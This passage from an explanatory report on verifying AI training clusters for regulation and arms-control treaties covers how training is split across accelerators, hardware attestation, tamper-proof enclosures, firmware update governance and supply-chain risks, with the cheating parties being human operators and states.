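# Verifying distributed AI training across clusters of secure hardware

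## What it means to verify a training cluster

Companies train large AI models on clusters, which are networks of thousands of accelerators (chips specialised for AI arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs) that work together on one computation. Verifying a training cluster means checking, from outside, that it is computing what its operator says it is. A regulator might want to do this to enforce a domestic rule on large training runs, or a government might want to check that another government is complying with a treaty that caps the size of the models either may train. In both cases the operator has secrets to protect, chiefly the model, the data and the code, so a useful method must show whether the operator's claim is true while revealing little else.

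Some of the components are already on sale, such as processors that encrypt their own memory and sign reports about themselves. Much of the rest is still at the design stage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the options using 18 expert interviews. It sketched a plausible answer to every implementation problem it identified, but many of the technologies involved had yet to be built or stress-tested.

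### One run, many accelerators

Computationally, a language model is a stack of matrices whose entries are the model's weights. In each training step, a batch of text passes forward through the stack. Each layer multiplies its input by its weights and passes on the result, known as activations. The program then compares the model's predictions with the real text and works backwards through the layers to compute gradients, which show whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the error. It adjusts all the weights and starts on the next batch.

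Nothing in this changes when the model outgrows a single chip. Training on ten thousand accelerators is abstractly the same computation as training on one, according to How To Scale Your Model's *Sharded Matrices and How to Multiply Them*, a chapter of Google's guide to large-scale training. The difference is that the arrays no longer fit in one chip's memory, so engineers have to split them. A later chapter, *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, covers four main ways of doing it:

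- Data parallelism gives each accelerator, or group of accelerators, a full copy of the weights and a different share of the text. The groups then average their gradients over the network, which keeps all the copies identical.
- Tensor parallelism cuts up the matrices themselves. If a layer computes Y = XW, and engineers cut W into two blocks of columns W₁ and W₂, one accelerator computes XW₁ while another computes XW₂, and the two exchange activations to assemble Y.
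- Fully sharded data parallelism leaves each accelerator with only a slice of the weights. It collects the missing slices from its neighbours just before a layer needs them.
- Pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers to successive accelerators, which pass activations down the line. Some sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains.

Engineers combine these methods freely. NVIDIA's *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) treats several of them as special cases of one scheme and reports a model with two trillion weights running on 12,288 GPUs. Engineers also keep changing the mix to suit the network. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how the team training the Apertus models on up to 4,096 GPUs fused many small gradient exchanges into fewer, larger ones. This changed the network traffic but not the mathematics. A verifier therefore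 cannot simply learn what normal traffic looks like and watch for departures from it.

The physical layout has levels too. A handful of accelerators share a server, or node, with the ordinary processors (CPUs) that manage them, and a rack holds up to a few dozen nodes. NVIDIA's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Inside the rack, a fast link called NVLink connects every GPU to every other at 3.6 terabytes a second per GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Between racks, traffic goes through network cards at only 0.2 terabytes (1.6 terabits) a second per GPU, so engineers try to keep the heaviest traffic inside a rack. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls this inter-rack network the backend and distinguishes it from the frontend, a separate network that leads to storage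 and the internet. The distinction matters for verification because outside data normally enters through the frontend.

*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's software for training on more than 100,000 GPUs in step. Meta's earlier Llama 3 run, on 16,000 GPUs, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, according to figures cited by Petrie and Aarne, and faulty hardware caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Any scheme for checking a cluster has to keep working when devices drop out and come back several times a day, without treating each failure as an attempt to cheat.

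### What a single accelerator shows

Someone watching a single accelerator in a distributed training run would see it receive blocks of numbers, multiply them by other blocks in its memory, add up some results and send them on. As Petrie and Aarne observe, each accelerator in isolation may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplication. A run within a legal limit and a run ten times over it can look the same from one accelerator, because they differ in how many other accelerators share the work and for how long. Training that starts from random weights can also look the same as training that continues an earlier, undeclared run.

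Petrie and Aarne describe two lies that a developer with its own data centre could tell about how it uses its chips. In the first, the developer says that 80% of its computing power answers customers' queries and 20% trains a model, when the whole data centre is working on one training run. In the second, it declares several unrelated training runs, one after another, which are really stages of a single large one. A verifier could not detect either lie from any one chip's count of its own operations, even if every chip counted perfectly.

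A single chip gives some information about a training run because its memory holds a piece of the model. The monitoring scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) relies on this, since a large enough piece of the weights can act as a fingerprint of the run that produced it. But a verifier who doesn't know the other pieces, or even how many there are, can use the piece as evidence only if the operator supplies a record of the whole run to compare it with. Measurements of the whole facility can also help. In simulations, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) identified at least 96% of training runs from the facility's power draw, with a 1% false-alarm rate, provided the operator made no effort to hide them. This shows that training is under way, but not which model is being trained, on what data, or how much computation came before.

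### Five questions

Suppose an operator claims that its cluster trained a certain model with fewer than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual unit of computation). That claim could be false in five ways.

1. Are the devices genuine? Software that imitates an accelerator can report any count its author likes. The verifier needs evidence that each report comes from a real, unaltered device with known firmware, the low-level code that runs the device.
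2. Which devices are connected? A thousand accurate counts give the wrong total if another thousand accelerators are feeding in results through a cable that nobody mentioned.
3. What data and prior computation went in? A file that the operator labels "training data" might contain the half-finished weights of an earlier run, and the FLOP behind those weights would vanish from the total.
4. Did the cluster run the declared program? The operator might describe one computation and load another, or start with the right one and depart from it halfway through.
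5. Did the cluster run anything else? Everything the operator says about the declared run may be true while a third of the machines spend their nights on a second model.

The order roughly reflects which checks depend on which. A signed list of input files proves little if the device that signed it is fake, and comparing the program with its declaration is of limited use if the declaration leaves out half the cluster.

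Baker and colleagues divide the problem differently, starting from what a treaty would need. For declared uses of computing power, they separate checking that models and outputs were produced as claimed (their subgoal 1A) from checking that the declared models, data and code have the required properties (1B). For undeclared uses, they separate accounting for everything done in known data centres (2A) from making sure that nobody has a hidden one (2B). The questions about devices, connections, inputs and the declared program all serve 1A, and the question about other work is 2A. Verifying a cluster can achieve part of 1B, since a verifier can compare a declared program with a rule such as a FLOP limit. But 1B also includes much harder questions, such as whether a model is dangerous, and a faithful record of the computation provides only the material for answering them. Verifying a cluster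 cannot achieve 2B, because even a perfect check on one building cannot show whether another exists. Finding secret clusters falls to chip registries, supply-chain monitoring and intelligence agencies.

### Who is checking whom

In the literature, the prover is the party that runs the cluster and makes a claim about it, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. The verifier suspects that the prover might cheat, and the prover suspects that the verifier might use the inspection to steal a model worth billions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) therefore requires that its monitoring device prevent the prover from smuggling significant amounts of information past it and the verifier from extracting the prover's secrets through it.

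How strong the checks must be depends on the kind of adversary they are meant to stop. A covert adversary breaks the rules only if it can still appear to comply, while an overt adversary is willing to break them openly. Petrie and Aarne examine three settings in which these adversaries appear.

In domestic oversight, the prover is a company and the adversary is covert. Whistleblowers are a constant danger, so Petrie and Aarne expect a scheme to involve only a few trusted employees. Those employees would favour firmware flaws that look like accidents, or tampering with a few devices that the company could later report as lost. Petrie and Aarne compare such a scheme with Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which took dozens of employees.

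In treaty verification, the prover is a state. It is still a covert adversary, because a state that intended to cheat openly would have no use for a verification system. But it has far more resources, possibly including hundreds of specialists who carry out this sort of secret operation for a living. It may also have helped design or manufacture the monitoring hardware, which would let it plant a subtle weakness there. Petrie and Aarne concede that such weaknesses may be very difficult to guard against with confidence.

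Treaty enforcement is harder still, because the hardware is supposed to stop forbidden computations from running at all, and a state may one day openly abandon the treaty. It could then have thousands of experts attack the devices it holds, and any flaw they found might unlock the whole fleet. Leaving traces of tampering for an inspector to find is enough against a covert adversary, but it doesn't help against an overt one, so the device has to disable itself before the attacker gets in.

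Verification doesn't need to be perfect in any of these settings. Petrie and Aarne's standard is that most actors should lose more than they gain by circumventing it. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for imperfect but useful verification, which is a strange choice, since that treaty has no standing inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a huge weapons programme in violation of it. Shavit's example of the START treaties is better. Under those treaties, Russia accepted random American inspections of its missiles in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

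### The cryptographic tools

Nearly all the proposals draw on the same small kit of standard techniques.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string. Anyone with the data can recompute the string, and nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same one. An operator can hand over the hash of a large file today and keep the file private. If a verifier asks for the file a year later, they can recompute the hash to detect any substitution.

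Public-key cryptography gives a device two linked keys, one secret and one public. Anybody can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the holder of the secret key can read. The device can also sign a message with its secret key, and anybody can check the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows which key signed the message and that nobody has altered the message since, but not that the message is true.

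Symmetric encryption uses one shared key to scramble and unscramble data. It is much faster than public-key cryptography, so designs for clusters typically use public-key cryptography once, to pass a temporary symmetric key (a session key) from one device to another, and then encrypt most of the traffic with the session key.

Attestation is a statement that a device signs with its own key, reporting its identity and the firmware or software it has loaded. It is often paired with a trusted execution environment, or TEE, a hardware-isolated area designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter its contents. But Petrie and Aarne judge that verification software resting on today's TEEs is probably not secure against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access, which the prover has in most of the settings above.

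### How few checks are enough

A large cluster generates far more records than anyone could examine, so a verifier has to sample. The arithmetic is kind to it. If a fraction p of the records are false, one random check misses the falsehoods with probability 1 − p, and k independent checks all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

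In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks have about a 96% chance of exposing misreporting that affects 0.1% of records. The formula does not include the total number of records, so 3,200 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million.

The result holds only if the prover commits to its records, for instance by handing over their hashes, before it learns which ones the verifier will pick. Each check must also reliably detect a false record, which is a serious problem in its own right for AI computations. Finally, the cheating has to be spread over many records. If the prover needs only one false entry among a million, such as one that disguises an old model as fresh training data, 3,200 checks will find it about 0.3% of the time. Sampling therefore suits violations that need a lot of computation, while rare, decisive events need to be checked every time.

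Shavit applied the same reasoning to physical inspections of chips. Instead of false records, he counts chips that logged a snapshot of the model while taking part in a forbidden run. Suppose a prover owns 100,000 H100s, a GPU that NVIDIA introduced in 2022, and the verifier wants a 90% chance of catching a run within a month of its end. For a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy some 4,000 of the chips for a year, 60 inspections a year suffice. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, needs only ten chips for a year, and catching it would take more than 24,000 inspections. Large violations take far fewer inspections to find than small ones, which is one reason the field concentrates on the largest training runs.

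### Where the proposals came from

Calls for AI developers to prove what they had previously only promised predate the current designs. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued for "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can support or count against. Its recommendations included security features for AI accelerators and a detailed measurement, by at least one laboratory, of the computing power used in a single project.

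Shavit's March 2023 paper proposed a plan for monitoring training. Chips would occasionally log the weights held in their memory, the operator would keep a record of each training run that could be used to show how those weights were produced, and governments would track chips from the factory onward so that none went missing. Shavit presented the plan as a high-level design, listed its unsolved problems, and acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might lack the security features it needed.

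*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo from August 2024, proposed moving the checking onto the hardware itself, with a small secure processor beside each accelerator. The processor would analyse the graph of a computation before it ran, for example to cap its FLOP count. It would also receive authenticated inputs from its counterparts on other accelerators, which lets the idea extend from single chips to clusters. The memo gave the end of 2025 as the hoped-for date for compelling prototypes, though it rated some of the components as low as level 2 on the technology readiness scale, where a concept exists but no working demonstration does. An interim report from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), set out the proposal at greater length.

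Three reports commissioned by ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, followed in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gave the overview, a report by Petrie and Aarne covered the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covered the uses in diplomacy. The design in these reports has two main components. The guarantee processor is a small, auditable processor that observes an accelerator's work and signs claims about it. The secure enclosure is a casing around both chips that reveals physical tampering or responds to it.

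David "davidad" Dalrymple, who conceived flexHEG, originally imagined devices that would enforce an agreed set of rules entirely by themselves, so that no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The overview report, which he co-wrote, calls this probably infeasible, at least at first. Malicious intent is not a technical property that a chip can measure. No one could justifiably trust the tamper protection to be flawless before it had been widely used, so early versions would also need occasional physical inspections. The revised proposal is more plausible but considerably less private, because inspectors would need a register of where the chips are.

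Later in 2025, Baker and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, placed flexHEG within a wider scheme of six layers of verification. One layer uses security features inside the chips, and two use separate devices that either tap the network or take physical measurements such as power draw. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A full version of any layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so the others could still work if one failed. The layers that rely on people are closest to being usable. Baker and colleagues warn that the technical layers will probably remain possible to circumvent until much more research is done.

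Estimates of the cost of that research are modest by the industry's standards. Petrie and Aarne outline a programme of $10 million to $100 million, and an essay by Nora Ammann and Dalrymple for IFP, a Washington think tank, suggests about $30 million over three years. Money may not be the main obstacle, however. A guarantee processor works between rival states only if both trust the same chip, and Cankaya and colleagues doubt that they easily could, because there are many ways to hide a flaw in one during design or manufacture. Their alternative needs no jointly trusted processor. It records hashes of all traffic crossing the data centre's boundary and uses passive optical splitters to let each side monitor what the other's equipment sends. But it shows less, because hashes taken at the boundary contain no information about what passes between the accelerators inside.

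## Proving that each accelerator is genuine and unaltered

A verifier that wants to know what happens inside a cluster, and not only what crosses its boundary, needs reports from the devices and evidence that the devices are genuine. Chip companies already sell hardware that supplies this evidence through attestation, mainly so that cloud customers can check a rented machine before sending it confidential data. These customers usually trust the cloud company to guard its buildings. Most of the unsolved problems arise because a treaty verifier can't trust the building's owner in this way, since the owner is the party under suspicion.

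### From a fixed key to a signed report

NVIDIA publishes few details of how attestation works on its GPUs, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process on an H100, partly by intercepting messages between its components. In outline, it goes like this:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret identity key into fuses on the chip. Every chip has a different key, nobody can change it afterwards, and only a small security processor inside the GPU can use it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the matching public key.
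2. When the GPU starts, it first runs code that is permanently fixed in the chip. This code checks NVIDIA's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, that firmware checks the next piece, and so on. The GPU also takes a hash of each component, known as a measurement. It mixes some of these measurements with its fused secret to derive a second key pair, the attestation key, and signs a certificate for it with the identity key.
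3. The verifier sends a challenge containing a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The GPU must include the nonce in its report, which stops the prover from replaying a report recorded before it altered the firmware.
4. The GPU signs the report with the attestation key. On an H100 the report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component or setting, and it also identifies the driver and firmware versions.
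5. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of them. It then downloads NVIDIA's signed list of reference values for those versions and compares them with the measurements. Any mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

Intel's server CPUs follow a similar pattern with an extra step. A virtual machine running under TDX, Intel's TEE technology, can produce only a local report, which a separate signing program on the same machine turns into one that outsiders can check. The security company CENSUS tested attestation for Intel CPUs and H100s together on Google Cloud, and the basic process worked. Its *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes calculating some of the expected measurements in advance and matching them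 exactly. However, CENSUS could not see part of the source code behind the virtual machine's firmware. A verifier in that position can confirm that the machine is running the firmware its supplier published, but does not know everything the firmware does.

Even a perfect attestation report covers only the device and what it has loaded, so a genuine GPU with unaltered firmware can still train a forbidden model. Attestation gives the verifier a key it can trust, which makes claims about the computation signed with that key worth checking.

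### One server, several reports

A server contains CPUs, GPUs and network cards, and each may have its own key and its own report. Valid reports from all of these devices don't prove that they are in the same machine. The nonce doesn't help, because the prover can forward it to a device in a different machine and send back that device's report.

Suppose a prover has modified 1,000 servers to under-report their work and left another ten unmodified. In a relay attack, software on each modified server forwards the verifier's challenges to an unmodified one, so the verifier receives a valid report about the wrong machine. A register of device identities would expose this simple version of the attack, because the same ten identities would appear in the reports for all 1,000 servers. However, a prover with enough unmodified machines elsewhere could avoid the duplicates.

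The usual way to stop a modified machine from passing off a genuine device's report as its own is to tie the report to a secret that only the genuine device holds. The device creates a key pair for the session and puts a hash of the public key in its report, next to the nonce. The verifier then encrypts its messages to that key. The modified machine can't read them because it doesn't have the private key.

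In NVIDIA's system, a program in the CPU's TEE checks the report from the GPU in the same server. The two chips negotiate a shared secret, from which they derive session keys for the different channels between them (44 keys on an H100, by Gu and colleagues' list). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that in the newer Blackwell generation, a remote verifier checks the CPU's and GPU's reports together, and the GPU releases its session keys only once the chain of evidence has been verified. A GPU that fails the check therefore can't exchange protected data with the CPU.

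*PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a way to check that two TEEs are on the same machine. Each TEE derives a key from the hardware it runs on. One encrypts a nonce with its key and the other tries to decrypt it, which works only if both are on the same machine and therefore have the same key. This method depends on a secret built into the shared hardware, so it doesn't obviously extend to a GPU or network card made by another company. Those need a negotiated session key or a sealed box around the whole assembly.

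Verification is least developed for network cards. Confidential computing normally treats them as untrusted, so software encrypts data before handing it over, which is enough to keep the data secret. But Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for outside developers to put a guarantee processor, ideally as an interlock that all of the accelerator's traffic must pass through. This card would need its own fixed key, measured boot and signed reports. The verifier would also have to know that the accelerator had no other route to the outside, such as a second cable, and a signature can't prove that.

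NVIDIA's arrangement has a further weakness. The remote verifier trusts the GPU because software in the CPU's TEE has checked it, so an attacker who defeats the CPU's protection can defeat the GPU's too. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that avoids this dependence. The team added a security unit and encryption engines to an accelerator made by the British company Graphcore, so the accelerator could attest to its own state without a trusted CPU. The additions took up less than 1% of the main chip and slowed standard training workloads by less than 5% on a development board. However, the prototype didn't encrypt the links between accelerators, and its security unit was a separate chip, which left the connections open to physical attack. The team expected later generations to fix both problems.

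### When the prover owns the building

SC Media reported that in 2025 researchers recovered attestation keys from current CPU TEEs using only inexpensive equipment and physical access to a server, and that this also undermined GPU attestation. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report that passes every cryptographic check.

Intel said in a security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), that the research did not change its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD also excludes attacks that need physical access, according to SecurityWeek. The companies may not be able to do much for existing chips anyway. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, argues that a robust fix requires hardware changes and that waiting for one is unrealistic.

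The chip companies' position is defensible for cloud computing, where the customer is mainly worried about hackers and prying administrators, and the cloud company has good reason to keep strangers away from its servers. But when the prover is a state or an AI company with its own data centre, it controls who has access to the servers. It can take one to a laboratory and spend months on it. Intel has excluded this kind of attacker, which is the one a treaty verifier most needs to stop.

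Attestation also doesn't reveal where a machine is. Flashbots points out that the evidence looks the same from a large data centre as from a garage. The industry has responded by certifying who owns each machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out Intel's draft format for a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. AMD has a comparable scheme for cloud companies, and Sakurai built a version that works across several makers' chips and adds about five milliseconds to each check. A customer can use these certificates to reject any machine outside a well-guarded data centre.

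A certificate issued by the machine's owner doesn't help if the owner is the suspect, and Sakurai's threat model explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. The idea might still be useful if an inspector issued the certificate after seeing the machine. A report forged with a stolen key still has to carry the identity of the machine the key came from, so a prover could not use one compromised server to impersonate a thousand registered ones. It would have to compromise all thousand, and an inspector could look for signs that someone had opened them.

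### Sealing the hardware

Petrie and Aarne propose a secure enclosure to protect against an attacker with physical access. Against a covert adversary, the enclosure only needs to be tamper-evident, so that signs of a break-in remain until an inspector arrives. Inspectors of nuclear material already rely on seals and round-the-clock cameras, and data centres typically have the cameras. A tamper-evident enclosure probably needs no battery, and it can't destroy a working chip by mistake. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing.

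A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts to a break-in while it is happening. One design runs a thin conductor back and forth through the walls and measures its electrical properties, which change if someone cuts it. Another measures how radio waves behave inside the enclosure. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages and sudden changes in temperature, and a battery keeps the system running when the power is off. In a talk titled *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) called for the enclosure to emit ultrasonic and electromagnetic noise to mask any signals that might leak the owner's secrets.

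A device can respond to tampering by erasing its keys, which is enough to protect data and prevent forged reports. To stop the owner from ever using the accelerator outside the rules, it has to ruin the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest charged capacitors that release a damaging surge of voltage, which engineers could add to existing boards. They also suggest antifuses, tiny one-way switches spread through the circuitry, though designers would have to build these into the chip from the start. Their most experimental idea is a coating of nanothermite, which burns hot enough to destroy components. Any of these methods makes false alarms expensive. If one device in a thousand triggered by mistake each year, an operator with 100,000 accelerators would lose 100 of them.

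A device can also derive its key from its enclosure. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a component whose tiny manufacturing irregularities can be measured and turned into a secret number. If the irregularities are in a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall, the device can recreate its key only while the wall is intact. Cutting through the wall destroys the key, even without a battery, and the device can no longer sign reports.

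PUFs have their own problems. Recreating the key may take seconds, while active sensors can react on the order of milliseconds. The key also passes through ordinary circuits whenever the device uses it, and a skilled attacker might read it there. Losing the key disables the accelerator only if it needs the key to run, for instance to decrypt its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that even then, a single rogue employee could leak the decrypted firmware, which might make every opened device usable again. A PUF therefore works best alongside active sensors, at least against a state that is prepared to break the rules openly.

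Companies have sold sealed cryptographic processors for decades. In April 2025, four products from IBM and Private Machines held the highest of the four levels in FIPS 140, the American standard for such devices. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Radio sensing existed as a prototype, but its developers had reported detection tests only with metal probes. All this evidence concerns other kinds of hardware, and the enclosure for AI accelerators was still a design.

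Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find it hard to estimate what this would cost per device. That cost matters more than whether a break-in is possible. If a specialist team needed two weeks to open each enclosure, a state could open ten in secret, but opening ten thousand would be a very large project and hard to hide.

### Cooling, repairs and the size of the box

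The existing sealed processors are small and run fairly cool. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, all of which must pass through the enclosure. The barrier could sit between the chip and its cooling plate, where it must be very thin and conduct heat well. Otherwise the cooling has to cross the boundary. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool, with radio sensors to check that its shape hasn't changed. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the box could pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

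Repairs are the other difficulty, because ideally nobody would reopen the enclosure. At the interruption rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run, a rack of 72 GPUs would cause about 14 interruptions a year. Many of those wouldn't require anyone to touch the hardware, but a rack that technicians could never open would steadily lose capacity.

Sealing each chip separately limits the damage from a fault or break-in to one accelerator. Manufacturers could also add the seal early in the supply chain, and an attacker would probably need advanced tools, such as a focused ion beam, to alter the circuits inside. But the enclosure has to fit each chip design closely, and data must be encrypted as soon as it leaves the chip. Sealing a whole tray or rack is easier because the box can follow standard dimensions and the connections inside it are already behind the barrier. However, a larger enclosure has more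 surface to defend and needs more repairs, and one successful break-in exposes many accelerators.

Operators could install spare accelerators in each sealed rack and stop using any that fail. This suits NVIDIA's NVL72, where GPUs connect through central switches. It is harder with Google's TPUs, which are connected in a grid, because traffic has to be routed around a dead chip. For a first system meant to detect secret cheating, a tamper-evident rack seems the most practical choice, with an inspector present whenever technicians open it.

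### Four routes to deployment

The guarantee processor and enclosure could be built into a new accelerator or added to an existing one. A developer could also change only the firmware or only the software, without new hardware. Petrie and Aarne compare these four routes, and the table gives their main conclusions.

| Route | Security against the owner | Time to deploy | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
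| Integrated hardware | Best: signals that stay inside the chip are hard to alter | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older accelerators | The accelerator's designer |
| Retrofitted hardware | Good if sealed, but easier to disconnect from the accelerator | 2 to 4 years if integration is simple | Data-centre operators and perhaps component makers |
| Firmware | Limited by the protection already on the chip, and hard for outsiders to audit | 2 to 4 years for a full system, sooner for simple functions | The maker of the component |
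| Software in a TEE | Probably inadequate against a sophisticated owner | Fastest, since CPUs and GPUs with TEEs are on sale | Little beyond the operator's |

The estimate for integrated hardware is the sum of two delays, counted from when a manufacturer begins serious work. Petrie and Aarne guess that it would take 1 to 4 years to add the changes to all leading accelerator designs. They then use data from the research institute Epoch AI to estimate that the previous generation would remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a manufacturer began at the end of 2026, older accelerators would stop being useful for frontier training between about September 2030 and late 2034. The second delay would be longer if companies bought new chips more slowly, because old chips would make up a larger share of the total for longer.

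Petrie and Aarne wanted a system ready for large-scale use by 2027, so they favour a retrofit built around the network card. They estimate that a tamper-evident enclosure based on existing methods would take only 2 to 10 person-years, and an open design for the guarantee processor only 10 to 40. They are much less sure how easily either would fit into a working data centre, and a poor fit would mean waiting for the accelerator designers.

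Firmware is harder to change than ordinary software because a device with secure boot accepts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, though physical tampering can sometimes defeat that check. Companies such as EQTY Lab and Mithril Security use keys in the hardware to sign a record of what a machine loaded, which can show an auditor how the machine was used. But the operator can run different software and produce no record, so this method can support verification but not enforcement. It could still serve as an interim measure until better hardware is available, particularly inside sealed and monitored racks.

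### Who can change the firmware

A verifier will want to update the checking firmware to fix a bug or lower a limit on computation. But anyone who can install new firmware can also switch the checks off. On most devices, the manufacturer alone signs updates. Petrie and Aarne propose that a guarantee processor instead require signatures from at least k of n named parties.

The device stores the n parties' public keys. When an update arrives, it hashes the file and checks each attached signature against the stored keys. It ignores signatures that match none of these keys and counts each party only once. It accepts the update if at least k parties have signed.

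The choice of k is political because any k of the n parties can impose a change, and any n − k + 1 can block one by refusing to sign. With five parties and k = 4, three allies can't rewrite the rules alone, but any two parties can hold up an urgent security patch. With k = 3, it takes three parties to block a patch, but three allies can make any change they want. Petrie and Aarne suggest using different thresholds for different changes, such as a supermajority to replace the whole system and a smaller majority to adjust a number within an agreed range.

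An update can also change k or the list of parties. In Dalrymple's view, a scheme could therefore start with one or a few governments and admit others later without new hardware. He would also allow updates that permanently rule out certain future policies, which might reassure owners who fear that the rules will keep tightening. Petrie and Aarne warn that if owners have a permanent right to fall back on some minimal version of the rules, nobody can repair a security flaw in that version without the owners' cooperation.

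Counting signatures doesn't stop an owner from reinstalling an old, properly approved version with a known flaw. Preventing that requires rollback protection, which makes the device reject any version numbered below a minimum held in secure memory. An owner might also decline to install a new version, but verification can tolerate this because the attestation report shows which version is running and the verifier can refuse to accept it. Enforcing an update would require the device to stop working unless it regularly received a licence specifying a minimum version. A three-month licence would let an owner ignore a new rule for up to three months, while very short licences would be a nuisance to operators. Even a cluster cut off from the internet could receive licences over a one-way link, which would not let data out.

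### Trusting the factory

All these protections assume that the chip matches its design and that nobody can certify a false key, but the manufacturer could break both assumptions. CENSUS notes that Intel has access to the private keys that certify attestation keys on its CPUs, so it could certify a new key at any time. A cloud customer might accept that risk, but a Chinese inspector checking an American data centre would have to consider what the US government could make Intel do.

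Vaswani and colleagues tried to reduce the number of people who need to be trusted. They assumed that attackers controlled everything after the designers sent the finished layout to the factory, including the loading of firmware and secrets. In their design, each device generates its own secret at the end of manufacturing, so the factory never has a list of keys that someone could steal. Users must still trust the designers and the authority that issues the certificates.

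A hardware Trojan, malicious circuitry hidden in the chip, is harder to rule out. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, places this risk mainly in the early stages of design and manufacturing, well before a chip can be inspected at the data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that international inspectors review the designs, monitor the factories and test a small random sample of finished chips. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists microscope imaging for comparing a chip with its design, and a public record that tracks each chip through production by a key derived from its physical irregularities. It also covers logic encryption, which locks the design so that the chip works only after its owner loads a key the factory never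 had.

Sampling detects some kinds of sabotage better than others. If someone alters the mask, the template that prints the circuits, every chip made from it has the same flaw, and examining a few may be enough to find it. But if only ten chips in a batch of 100,000 are swapped, testing 100 chips from the batch has only about a 1% chance of including a swapped one. The difficulty of catching swaps is another argument for integrated hardware, because a guarantee processor printed on the same die as the accelerator is difficult to leave out or exchange later.

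A guarantee processor would be much easier to inspect than an accelerator, because it can be small and simple, and its designers can publish everything without giving away trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne also suggest running the checks on an FPGA, a chip whose logic is configured after manufacture. Its regular structure makes oddities easier to spot, and a saboteur at the factory can't be sure where the important logic will end up. Or a device could contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority. A Trojan in only one of them then couldn't get a false claim approved, but each extra supplier might also sabotage the accelerator.

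Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single existing countermeasure gives enough protection. They recommend using several layers of checks, applying the strictest to the chips whose compromise would do the most harm, and having neutral third parties do the checking where companies won't open their factories to rivals. A guarantee processor would warrant the strictest checks, since one hidden flaw in its design could invalidate the reports from every cluster that used it.

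## Joining accelerators with encrypted links

Even a trustworthy guarantee processor can report only what it observes. If it sits beside the accelerator, the operator might feed it false readings or run a cable around it. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour making it an interlock that all the accelerator's traffic must pass through. Interlocks on different accelerators could encrypt the traffic between them and, by controlling the keys, establish which devices are working together. This system is still a design. NVIDIA already sells accelerators with encrypted links, but it built them to keep customers' data secret, not to verify which devices work together.

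### Where the interlock goes

An interlock can work from the accelerator's inputs and outputs, with little information about how the chip works. Accelerator designers would therefore have fewer secrets to share, and engineers could adapt the interlock to new chips more quickly. The interlock could be a block of circuitry on the accelerator's die, a small chip beside the accelerator, part of the accelerator's memory, or a separate device that acts as a network relay or switch.

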